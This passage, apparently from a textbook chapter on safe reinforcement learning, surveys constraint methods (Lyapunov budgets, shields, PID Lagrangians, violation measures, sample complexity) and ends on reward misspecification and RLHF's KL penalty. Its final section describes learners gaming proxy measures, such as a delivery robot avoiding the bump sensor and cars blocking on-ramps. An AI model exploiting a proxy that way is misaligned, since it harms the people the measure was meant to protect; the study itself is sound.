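A limit on the whole episode doesn't tell the agent what it may do in a particular state. One way to find out is to give each state s a budget L(s) for all the cost still to come. The budget at the start must be no more than d, and in every state the agent must choose its actions so that

expected cost now + expected L(s′) ≤ L(s).

Applying this inequality at each successive state shows that the expected total cost can't exceed the budget at the start. L is called a Lyapunov function, after the mathematician who used similar functions to prove that physical systems are stable. Chow and colleagues applied the idea to CMDPs in 2018.

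The learner can build the budget from a policy that already respects the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and a trusted policy has an expected cost of 2 over six steps. Dividing the spare 3 units equally gives 0.5 per step. In any state, the learner may depart from the trusted policy if this adds no more than 0.5 to the expected cost. This local rule is stricter than the original limit, since it forbids a single detour that adds 2 even though the total would be only 4. The learner could take the detour with probability one quarter, or recalculate the budget after an update, which might allow a larger increase. The rule also depends on accurate estimates of future cost, so with neural networks the guarantee is only approximate.

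Safety layers, which Dalal and colleagues introduced in the same year, correct actions instead of policies. The layer sits between the policy and the motors and predicts a measured quantity, such as closeness to a wall, one step ahead. If the proposed action a would take it over the limit, the layer substitutes the nearest action that wouldn't. The prediction is linear in the action, so the correction has a simple formula:

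a_safe = a − g × max(0, c + g·a − limit)/(g·g),

where c is the present reading plus any drift, and g describes the effect of the action. Suppose c = 0.7, the limit is 0.9, g = (0.5, 0) and the policy proposes (0.8, 0.3). The predicted reading is 1.1, so the layer changes the action to (0.4, 0.3), which brings the prediction down to exactly 0.9. This takes very little computation. But the layer looks only one step ahead, and for a robot travelling too fast towards a staircase there may be no action left that works.

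Shields look further ahead. A shield is a table of the actions that the agent may take in each state, and the agent cannot choose any others. To build one, the designer usually needs a model of everything that affects safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows how to build a shield from recorded data instead, if the designer knows which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible:

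1. For each transition, the method calculates a range that probably contains the true probability.
2. For each action, it computes the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. It assumes the worst probabilities in these ranges and the safest possible behaviour afterwards.
3. It allows the action if the resulting risk of failure is below a threshold θ.

Suppose an action led to an unsafe state in 5 per cent of its records and was otherwise harmless. There are 1,600 possible transitions, and the ranges estimated for their probabilities must all be correct with probability 0.9. With 100 records of the action, its risk could be as high as 0.28, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. With 1,000 records, the highest possible risk within the range falls to 0.12, so the shield allows it.

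The threshold limits the risk of one action followed by the safest behaviour, but a policy can take many risky actions in a row. If each allowed shortcut has a 15 per cent chance of failure, an agent that takes ten of them has an 80 per cent chance of failing at least once. According to the paper, the method ignores past risk to keep the calculation tractable. It counts a policy as "safe" if the policy uses only allowed actions, which is a much weaker condition than a 20 per cent limit on the risk of the whole trip. In practice, if a state has no action below the threshold, the method allows the least risky action and any others with nearly the same risk.

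### Being able to return

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions. The same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent takes it. They object to the common assumption of ergodicity, that the agent can always get from any state to any other, because it rules out irreversible accidents. The stronger version that CUCRL2 needs also rules them out.

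Their allowed set contains the policies that let the agent return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98, if someone recalls it at a random moment. A learner that doesn't know its environment must be able to choose a way home using what it knows, so it isn't enough that one exists. Suppose a robot drops into a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and it can't tell which is which. A way home exists, but the robot will choose the wrong exit half the time.

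Planning with average probabilities is also dangerous. Suppose a door on the way home is equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, so a robot that keeps pushing will certainly get through eventually. In reality, the robot has a 0.5 probability of being stuck for good.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a policy meeting their condition exists is NP-hard, so they enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their planner uses average probabilities but subtracts a penalty wherever it is uncertain. If a move either always works or never does, and the learner believes it works with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1−q) per attempt. For the door, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the benefit of pushing. The planner therefore estimates the chance of getting home as zero, whereas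 average probabilities alone would give one. The true chance is 0.5, so the planner's estimate is pessimistic but safe.

The planner first finds the policy most likely to get the agent home, and then the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return high enough. The second step is a CMDP, and its solution usually chooses some actions at random, like the mixture of A and B. In the experiments this randomness sometimes made the agent wander, so the researchers had it take the safest action that the policy proposed.

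They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, with a height map from satellite images. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees. This is how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its map:

| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
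| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Even under the strictest of these requirements, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did without a constraint, because the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and could collect no more data. Most safety constraints slow exploration down, though. The constraint also increased computing time, from 1.6 seconds per step to about 6 at the 0.98 level. A required chance of 1 was impossible to meet on this terrain.

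*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation, for environments where actions have predictable results. Its agent starts from a few places the designer knows are safe and expands outward, trying only moves that its data show to be safe.

### What the limit applies to

The guarantee a limit provides depends on whether it applies to the total cost, the present state or all future states. For example, a robot speeding towards a staircase can be within a limit on its present state and still be certain to fall.

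| Limit on | Requirement | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The cost averages at most d per episode | Half of all episodes cost more than d |
| Cost in every state | The present state is within its limit | The robot is safe now but can no longer stop in time |
| Safety for all future time | The present state and every later one are within their limits | Violations caused by errors in the model or the estimates |

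A policy that respects the limit in every state it ever visits is also safe for all future time. But a learner that checks each state only when it gets there can respect the limit so far and still violate it later. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) argues that driving and robot manipulation need limits in every state, which the usual CMDP methods don't consider. Its method tracks the highest cost so far in each episode and limits the expected value of that maximum. This stops an agent from offsetting one severe violation with many harmless steps, but the limit still applies to an average over episodes.

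Another option is to limit the probability that the agent ever leaves a safe region. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits this probability, but it is stricter than necessary. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds showing that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between safety and reward. A limit on expected cost can also be equivalent to a limit on this probability if cost is defined suitably. Berducci and Grosu assign a cost of 1 to a violation and end the episode there, so an episode's total cost is at most 1 and, without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a violation.

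Control engineers can keep a system safe for all future time if they know how it moves. The robot, for example, must never let its stopping distance exceed its distance to the staircase. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Learn With Imagination* that such methods require detailed prior knowledge of the dynamics, which is usually hard to obtain. A learner without that knowledge has to estimate which states are still recoverable. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) alternates between improving the region of recoverable states and improving the policy. In theory, the region never shrinks and eventually becomes as large as possible, and the value of each state inside it never falls. This monotonic improvement in both safety and return assumes accurate estimates.

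Those estimates may get worse as the learner gets safer, because it needs examples of violations to find the boundary of the safe region, and a safe policy produces few of them. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bound on the estimation error grows as the share of violations in the data falls. A learner could therefore become safe, estimate the boundary less accurately, and start to violate the limit again.

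### Combining two definitions

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a shield to SPIBB, the offline method that copies the baseline where data are scarce. The shield is meant to keep the agent away from unsafe states, and SPIBB to keep it from performing worse than the baseline, since neither method does both. The combined method first removes the blocked actions from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the allowed ones. It then runs SPIBB from this shielded baseline and never gives a blocked action any probability.

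With high probability, the final policy uses only allowed actions and performs at least as well as the shielded baseline, up to the usual slack. It may still perform worse than the original baseline. In the earlier example of the junction with four exits, the baseline's estimated value was 6.3. If the shield blocks the lift, that value drops to 5.6. SPIBB then raises it to 6.5, but the guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline's 5.6.

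In the experiments, the shield usually improved returns, especially with small datasets. In the largest test, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it at every dataset size. With plenty of data, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well, so the shield did not prevent the learner from finding good policies.

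Berducci and Grosu apply the statistical methods used for baseline safety to the costs in a CMDP. Their method reweights recorded costs to estimate those of the new policy, and accepts that policy only if an upper bound on each cost is no higher than the old policy's cost. With k costs, each test may fail with probability δ/k, so the total failure probability is at most δ. The guarantee doesn't cover return, which may fall. If the user replaces the old policy's cost with a fixed limit, the same test checks whether the new policy belongs to the allowed set.

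The proof has gaps. The method can only estimate the old policy's cost, so a worse policy can pass if the estimate is too high. It also assumes that the average of the reweighted costs is normally distributed. More seriously, the algorithm keeps training a rejected policy and tests it again on the same data, but the proof covers only one test, so the failure probabilities can add up. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* avoids this by testing a single candidate.

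Both methods decide whether to accept a finished policy. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) introduces a method for a learner that starts outside the allowed set and has not yet located its boundary. Projecting the policy directly onto the set would rely on poor early estimates, so SafeMPO makes the policy a little safer at each step. It first solves a simplified problem without a neural network, which gives a solution guaranteed to be closer to the allowed set. It then trains the network to imitate that solution.

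For example, if each update halved the excess over a limit of 5, costs would fall from 9 to 7, 6 and then 5.5. Requiring only that the cost never rises would not ensure such progress. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the allowed set. But the early policies still break the limit, and the network has to imitate each solution well enough to preserve the progress.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* tries to improve return and safety in the same update. It measures risk with a function F that gives warning of future violations:

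F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) × E[F(s′)].

Here u(s) is zero if the state is within its limits and approaches 1 as the violation gets worse. F is zero only if the policy will never violate a limit from that state on. If u could only be 0 or 1 and γ were 0.99, a violation sure to happen in 100 steps would give F = 0.37, and one sure to happen in 10 steps would give F = 0.90. The learner can therefore respond to the danger long before a sparse cost signal would show it.

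The direction that raises return fastest often increases risk. When this happens, the method removes from each direction the part that works against the other, then combines what is left. In the two-parameter example, return rises fastest along (1, 0) and cost falls fastest along (−0.6, −0.8). If we use cost as the measure of risk, the corrected directions are (0.64, −0.48) and (0, −0.8), and a step of length 1 along their average raises the return by 0.45 and lowers the cost by 0.45. From a cost of 7, CPO's recovery step would lower the cost by 1 but also lower the return by 0.6. The combined step brings the cost down to the limit more slowly but doesn't lower the return.

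The paper proves that every such update raises return and lowers average risk if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. The safe step size doesn't depend on how strongly the two directions conflict, but the gains shrink as the directions get closer to opposite. If they are almost exactly opposite, the method follows only the risk direction, and the return may fall. Under stronger assumptions, the paper also proves that within a finite number of updates the learner gets close to the lowest risk its policies can achieve and then stays there.

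The lowest achievable risk may not be zero, and the user doesn't set a limit that every policy must meet. The method therefore guarantees a form of monotonic improvement in two quantities, but doesn't guarantee that policies stay inside a fixed allowed set. The proofs assume that each action has a predictable result, and in practice the learner estimates both gradients from samples. In a simulated braking task, the trained policy stopped the car in time from all 15 starting positions tested, and its penalty for braking effort and speed averaged about 1 per cent above the optimum.

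## Do constrained learners respect their limits during training?

In the first large benchmark, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) broke its cost limits more than Lagrangian methods did. This was unexpected because CPO is designed to keep every policy near its limit, while Lagrangian methods are supposed to meet the limit only once training has converged. Costs in this section are undiscounted totals per episode unless otherwise noted.

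### Results from Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, in 2019. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes at random before every episode. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 environments with constraints. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5 per cent.

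*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives average results at the end of training from three runs per environment. The scores are relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores costs.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
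| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment. With Doggo, it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. CPO had kept its predicted cost within the limit, so Achiam attributes the violations to prediction errors. In the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, it was safer than a Lagrangian method, but the tasks were easier. The comparison is also a little unfair to CPO because the 2021 version left out the learned failure predictor that gave the original a safety margin.

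The Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit but gave up most of the return. On the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return, although ordinary PPO learned to walk. A robot that can't walk rarely runs into hazards, so a low violation score is hard to interpret without the return.

The last column measures safety during training, but Achiam concedes that this measure can hide oscillation. A learner whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 50 has the same average cost as one whose episodes all have a cost of 25.

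### Why the price of cost overshoots

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw costs oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments when they used the ordinary Lagrangian method.

This happens because the multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and then pushes the cost too low. It therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Convergence proofs typically require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so a learner may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

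Stooke and colleagues replaced this rule with PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative, which is one of the most widely used techniques in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂).

Δ is the current cost minus the limit. I is the running total of Δ and can't go below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The user chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

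Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01 and the cost is falling from 45. The last column adds a proportional term with K_P = 0.02.

| Cost | Price, integral term only | Price with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With the proportional term, the Lagrange multiplier is highest when the violation is worst and is already falling by the time the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term reacts even earlier. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, still within the limit, a K_D of 0.02 adds 0.2 to the multiplier.

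In a button-pressing task with the Doggo robot, the proportional term removed the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 and kept returns high. A large integral gain, K_I, also removed them, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell. Across four environments, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training for all but the largest values of K_I. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the Doggo task. These results are experimental, and PID control does not bound how far a policy can exceed the limit.

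The right gains also depend on the units of reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the weight on cost must be ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Learning then looked almost the same when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Safety Gym and its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, made PPO-Lagrangian a popular baseline, and researchers are still looking for better ways to set its Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control of the multiplier remains fragile because gains that suit one task rarely suit another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates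 how much the constrained quantity is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier and corrects for it immediately.

Their method also lowers the cost target gradually to the final limit. If the cost begins at a steady 65, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per update, the target is 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. This lets the learner exceed the final limit early in training so that it can progress towards it more smoothly.

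On benchmarks from OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent, their size by up to 89 per cent and average costs by up to 67 per cent, with competitive returns. These are maximum reductions, so we can't infer the typical reduction from them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their method lags less than integral control if one of its gains is above a threshold. They say this removes the need for trial and error, but a user would have to know or guess how strongly the unknown drift responds to changes in cost, because the threshold depends on it.

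### When costs look too low

Even a well-chosen penalty weight does little good if the learner underestimates the constraint cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify such underestimates as a key cause of constraint violations during training.

The bias comes from choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. The learner then uses this figure to estimate the costs of earlier states, which makes those estimates too low as well. Deep learning methods rarely compare every action, but they have the same bias when they adjust the policy towards actions with low estimated costs.

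Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with average costs over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both CPO and the PID method consistently underestimated costs in several environments. This may help explain why CPO exceeded its cost limits in Safety Gym even though its predicted costs were within them.

One remedy, MICE, stores recent unsafe states in memory. When a new state resembles the stored ones, the learner adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity. The weight on this extra cost rises when the cost estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. It also shrinks as training goes on, so that the estimates can converge to the ordinary costs. Because the true costs are unknown, the learner estimates these errors from sampled trajectories.

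MICE reduced violations significantly and earned returns comparable to those of existing methods. But any extra cost makes a learner more cautious, so the reduction alone doesn't prove that underestimation caused the violations. The direct measurements of the bias are stronger evidence. The memory also only helps the learner avoid dangers it has already met, so it can't prevent the first violation of each kind.

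### How to count violations

Theorists usually measure safety during training by adding up violations over all episodes. The result depends on whether a safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. If it can, the total over K episodes is

max(0, Σ_k [J_C(π_k) − d]).

The stricter measure, called strong violation, counts only the excesses:

Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

The earlier Lagrangian learner alternates between policy A, with a cost of 8, and policy B, with a cost of 2, under a cost limit d of 5.

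| Episode | Expected cost | Excess | Total with offsets | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | +3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 6 |

By the first measure, this learner's total violation is zero after four episodes, although it broke the limit in two of them. After 1,000 episodes the total would still be zero, but the strong violation would be 1,500. A theorem that lets episodes under the limit offset those over it therefore can't rule out oscillation.

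Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue against letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones in areas such as automated anaesthesia, where a few severe overdoses may do irreversible harm. Strong violation excludes such offsets, but it is calculated from expected costs, so it does not count high costs that arise by chance in a single episode.

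### The data needed for a safe final policy

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a good policy. They consider problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where each step's reward and cost are between 0 and 1. The returned policy must earn within ε of the best return possible within the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is

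SAH³/ε² if the policy may exceed the limit by ε, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all.

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. It is unrelated to the slack that ζ stood for in baseline safety.

The first figure matches the best possible for a problem with no constraint, so adding a constraint requires almost no extra data if small violations are acceptable. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the first figure is 4 million episodes. Forbidding violations raises this to 400 million if ζ is 1, and to 40 billion if ζ is 0.1.

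The extra factor of H²/ζ² arises because the learner has to aim for a cost of d − Δ, slightly below the limit d, to be sure of meeting the limit despite errors in its estimates. It can reach that cost by mixing the best policy with the most cautious one, using the cautious one a fraction Δ/ζ of the time. This can lower the return by as much as HΔ/ζ, because no episode can earn more than H. To keep the loss within ε, the margin Δ can be at most εζ/H, and the estimates have to be accurate to within that margin. Replacing ε with εζ/H in the first formula gives the second.

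Neither result makes training safe. "Zero violation" refers to the policy that the learner returns at the end. During training, the algorithm uses deliberately low estimates of cost to avoid ruling out good policies too early, so some of the policies it tries may exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues do bound the violations during training, but with the measure that allows offsets. These guarantees may be enough for a company that trains in a simulator, but a robot learning on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in 400 million episodes before it returned a safe policy.

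### Keeping strong violation nearly constant

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, also guarantees that strong violation during training grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes T. It keeps its target cost below the real limit by a margin that starts wide and narrows as the estimates improve.

Earlier methods also used safety margins, but their proofs only required the margins to cover the total error across episodes, so a large margin in one episode could make up for one that was too small in another. When violations can't be offset this way, the margin has to be large enough in every episode. FlexDOME's margin therefore shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover, which limits the total violation. The algorithm also penalises extreme policies and extreme Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the constraints), which damps the oscillation.

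FlexDOME loses a lot of reward in exchange for this safety. Its regret, also counted without offsets, grows with T^(5/6), whereas some earlier methods achieve √T for both regret and strong violation. After a million episodes, again ignoring constants, those methods would have 1,000 of each, while FlexDOME would have a regret of 100,000. Halving the average regret per episode takes 64 times as many episodes with FlexDOME, compared with 4 times for the others.

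FlexDOME's latest policy also approaches the best one. The √T methods guarantee this only for an average over all their policies, and in the four-episode example the average meets the limit even though every second policy breaks it. Earlier methods with a guarantee for the latest policy had strong violation that grew as T^(6/7) or faster. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small problems with finite numbers of states and found violations close to zero in each episode.

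FlexDOME doesn't need to start from a safe policy. Its first policy chooses actions uniformly at random, so it can easily break the limit. The algorithm does require a rough estimate of how far below the limit some policy can get, because this determines the largest penalty it can apply for breaking the limit.

### Why zero violation needs prior knowledge

No algorithm is guaranteed to avoid early violations without some knowledge of the environment. In the earlier example of a room with two exits, one of which leads to a pit, any policy has at least a 50 per cent chance of choosing the pit in one of the two possible layouts. If a fall has a cost of 1, no policy is guaranteed to meet a limit of 0.3 in the first episode.

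The usual remedy is to give the learner a policy that is known to be safe. In Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least a margin m. It chooses at random between this policy and a new one before each episode. If the new policy could cost as much as w and the trusted policy costs at most b, it uses the trusted policy with probability

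(w − d)/(w − b).

With a limit of 5, b = 4 and w = 8, this is 0.75, so the learner can try the new policy in one episode out of four. If the trusted policy had b = 2 instead, the larger margin below the limit would let the learner try the new policy in half of its episodes and learn faster.

The algorithm of Zuo and Stradi takes advantage of this by first looking for a more cautious policy. It finds one whose margin is at least half the Slater constant ζ, without breaking the limit on the way, and then explores from that policy instead. Its regret is of order

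√T/ζ + 1/(mζ),

and they prove that no algorithm that stays safe can do better, apart from logarithms. Suppose m is 0.1, ζ is 2 and T is a million. Exploring from the original policy throughout gives a regret of about 10,000, while switching to the more cautious one first gives about 505. This works even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

With high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. But as with EpsMix, the expected cost is an average over the random choice of policy, so in the example, the learner spends a quarter of its episodes running a policy that may cost 8.

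If the user can't supply a safe policy, a comparable algorithm from 2025 limits strong violation to the order of 1/ζ⁴. This bound doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but 1/ζ⁴ is 10,000 when ζ = 0.1.

A model of the environment can replace a safe policy if the model's maximum error is known. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a model that lists every state an action might lead to. The learner takes an action only if every state on the list is safe and offers another action that meets the same condition. As the learner collects data, the lists get shorter and the set of permitted actions grows, until neither can improve further.

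They prove that this expansion is possible only if data from inside the permitted set also carry information about actions outside it. Some form of continuity provides this link. For instance, if two actions that differ by 0.1 can never lead to states more than 0.2 apart, testing one of them narrows down what the other can do. The method expanded the permitted set without any violations on classic control tasks. It assumes that actions have predictable results. Finding the most precise model the data allow is NP-hard, so the practical version uses an approximation.

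### Learning from a cautious policy on real hardware

Researchers have also applied these ideas to small real robots. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that at least one policy is known to be safe, and describes guaranteed safety without any prior knowledge as unrealistic. Its learner first spends a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies that will teach it most about the environment, which enlarges the set of policies it can prove safe. It pursues reward only after these episodes, and its performance during them can be arbitrarily poor.

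SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), avoids the separate phase. It starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the action if the total is below the limit and otherwise switches to the cautious policy.

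Suppose the limit is 5 and there is no discounting. If the robot has already incurred a cost of 2 and the pessimistic estimate is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and it can go ahead. If it has incurred 3.5 and the estimate is 1.8, the total is 5.3 and the cautious policy takes over.

SOOPER plans in a learned model where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would go on to collect, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely collect more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states keeps it exploring.

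One theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, every episode meets a limit on expected discounted cost and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. It requires smooth dynamics with known bounds and a model whose stated uncertainty covers the true dynamics. The cautious policy must also be safe in every environment that is plausible at the start, and its expected cost must be no higher than the best allowed policy's from every state. A policy from a simulator may fail the last condition in states that the simulator models poorly.

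In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policies under one set of dynamics and continued learning under another. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout all five and did at least as well as any other method that met it. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

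Vignola and colleagues' method requires a policy to respect the limit in every sampled model of the environment. It replaces SOOPER's exploration bonus with a second constraint, which requires each policy to visit states uncertain enough to be informative. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the learner uses it. If no safe policy meets it, the learner stops exploring.

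At that point its policy is close to the best one it could have reached by gradual changes through safe policies. There may be a better safe policy elsewhere. If a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or right but every route in between hits it, a learner that starts on the left may never discover the route on the right.

In simulation, the method met the limit in every episode on two standard control tasks. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both, which is good evidence that the sampled models contribute to safety. In three runs on a real race car, the full method improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the average-model version lost more energy in collisions. The limit applied to this energy loss, so a positive limit would still allow some contact with the tyres.

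The guarantees don't extend to the race cars. Both experiments used small groups of neural networks to represent uncertainty, while the theorem of Vignola and colleagues relies on having enough random models that one is close to the truth. Suppose a random model has a 5 per cent chance of being close enough for each state variable. With four variables, the learner needs about 480,000 models to be 95 per cent sure that one is close enough for all four. With ten variables, it needs about 31 trillion. The race car's observations had 45 variables.

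Five runs are also too few to establish a low failure rate. A method that broke its limit in 45 per cent of training runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing all five without a violation.

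## What do the guarantees miss when the reward or cost is wrong?

Monotonic improvement and baseline safety compare measured returns, and an allowed set of policies is usually defined by a limit on measured cost. If these measurements don't reflect what people care about, a learner can satisfy all three definitions of safety and still do harm.

Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it scans at the destination, but the company wants parcels to arrive intact. A front sensor counts bumps, with a limit of 4 per shift. The robot learns to drive faster, breaks more parcels and bumps into things mostly while reversing.

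| Policy | Parcels scanned | Parcels intact | Bumps recorded | All bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (the baseline) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 12 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 14 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The measured return rises from 10 to 12 to 14, so the run passes the tests for monotonic improvement and baseline safety. The true return goes from 10 to 11 to 7, so the run should fail both. The actual bumps also reach more than twice the limit, although the recorded bumps stay within it.

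More data would not reveal the problem, because the third policy's measured reward would still average 14 after a million shifts. The failure probability δ accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample of measured rewards.

### How much error a guarantee can absorb

Part of the guarantee survives if the error is small everywhere. Suppose the measured reward differs from the true reward by at most e in every state and for every action. The normalised return is a weighted average of the rewards at each step, so the measured return J̃ of any policy is also within e of its true return J. In a comparison of two policies, the new one may look e too good and the old one e too bad, which gives

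J(π′) − J(π) ≥ J̃(π′) − J̃(π) − 2e.

A measured gain therefore guarantees a true gain only if it exceeds 2e. With rewards between 0 and 1 and e = 0.05, a measured rise from 0.60 to 0.75 means a true gain of at least 0.05. A measured rise from 0.60 to 0.68 could be a true loss of as much as 0.02.

This condition is hardest for cautious algorithms to meet because their steps are so small. In the depot example, conservative policy iteration guaranteed a gain of 0.00125 per update, so e would have to be below 0.000625. The error doesn't accumulate, though. If the measured return never falls, the true return cannot be more than 2e below its starting value, because only the errors for the first and latest policies matter. A limit d on normalised cost needs an allowance of just e, since the limit is a known number. Keeping the measured cost below d − e keeps the true cost below d.

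Such a bound is rarely available, because it has to hold even in states that nobody has examined. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases the true and measured rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic, where the true goal is short commutes and the measured reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving quickly while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

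### The reference model as a baseline

Language models have the same problem because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called the reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. It usually assumes that the chance of people preferring one response depends on its lead in score. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. The language model then learns to maximise

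E[measured reward] − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is usually the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence here compares whole responses, and β sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized.

This penalty defines an allowed set of policies close to the reference model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest measured reward of all policies within a certain divergence from the reference, and β determines the size of that divergence. The set stays centred on one model, whereas a trust region moves with each update. The reference model is also a baseline that developers hope the trained model will beat, but the objective doesn't require the trained model's true performance to be at least as good.

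Staying close to the reference policy limits the loss in true reward, even when that reward is unknown. If the true reward of a response is between 0 and 1, the average can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the two policies. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a loss of at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2 or more, the formula gives a limit of at least 1, which is uninformative because the average can't fall by more than 1 anyway.

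### When does a good proxy stay good?

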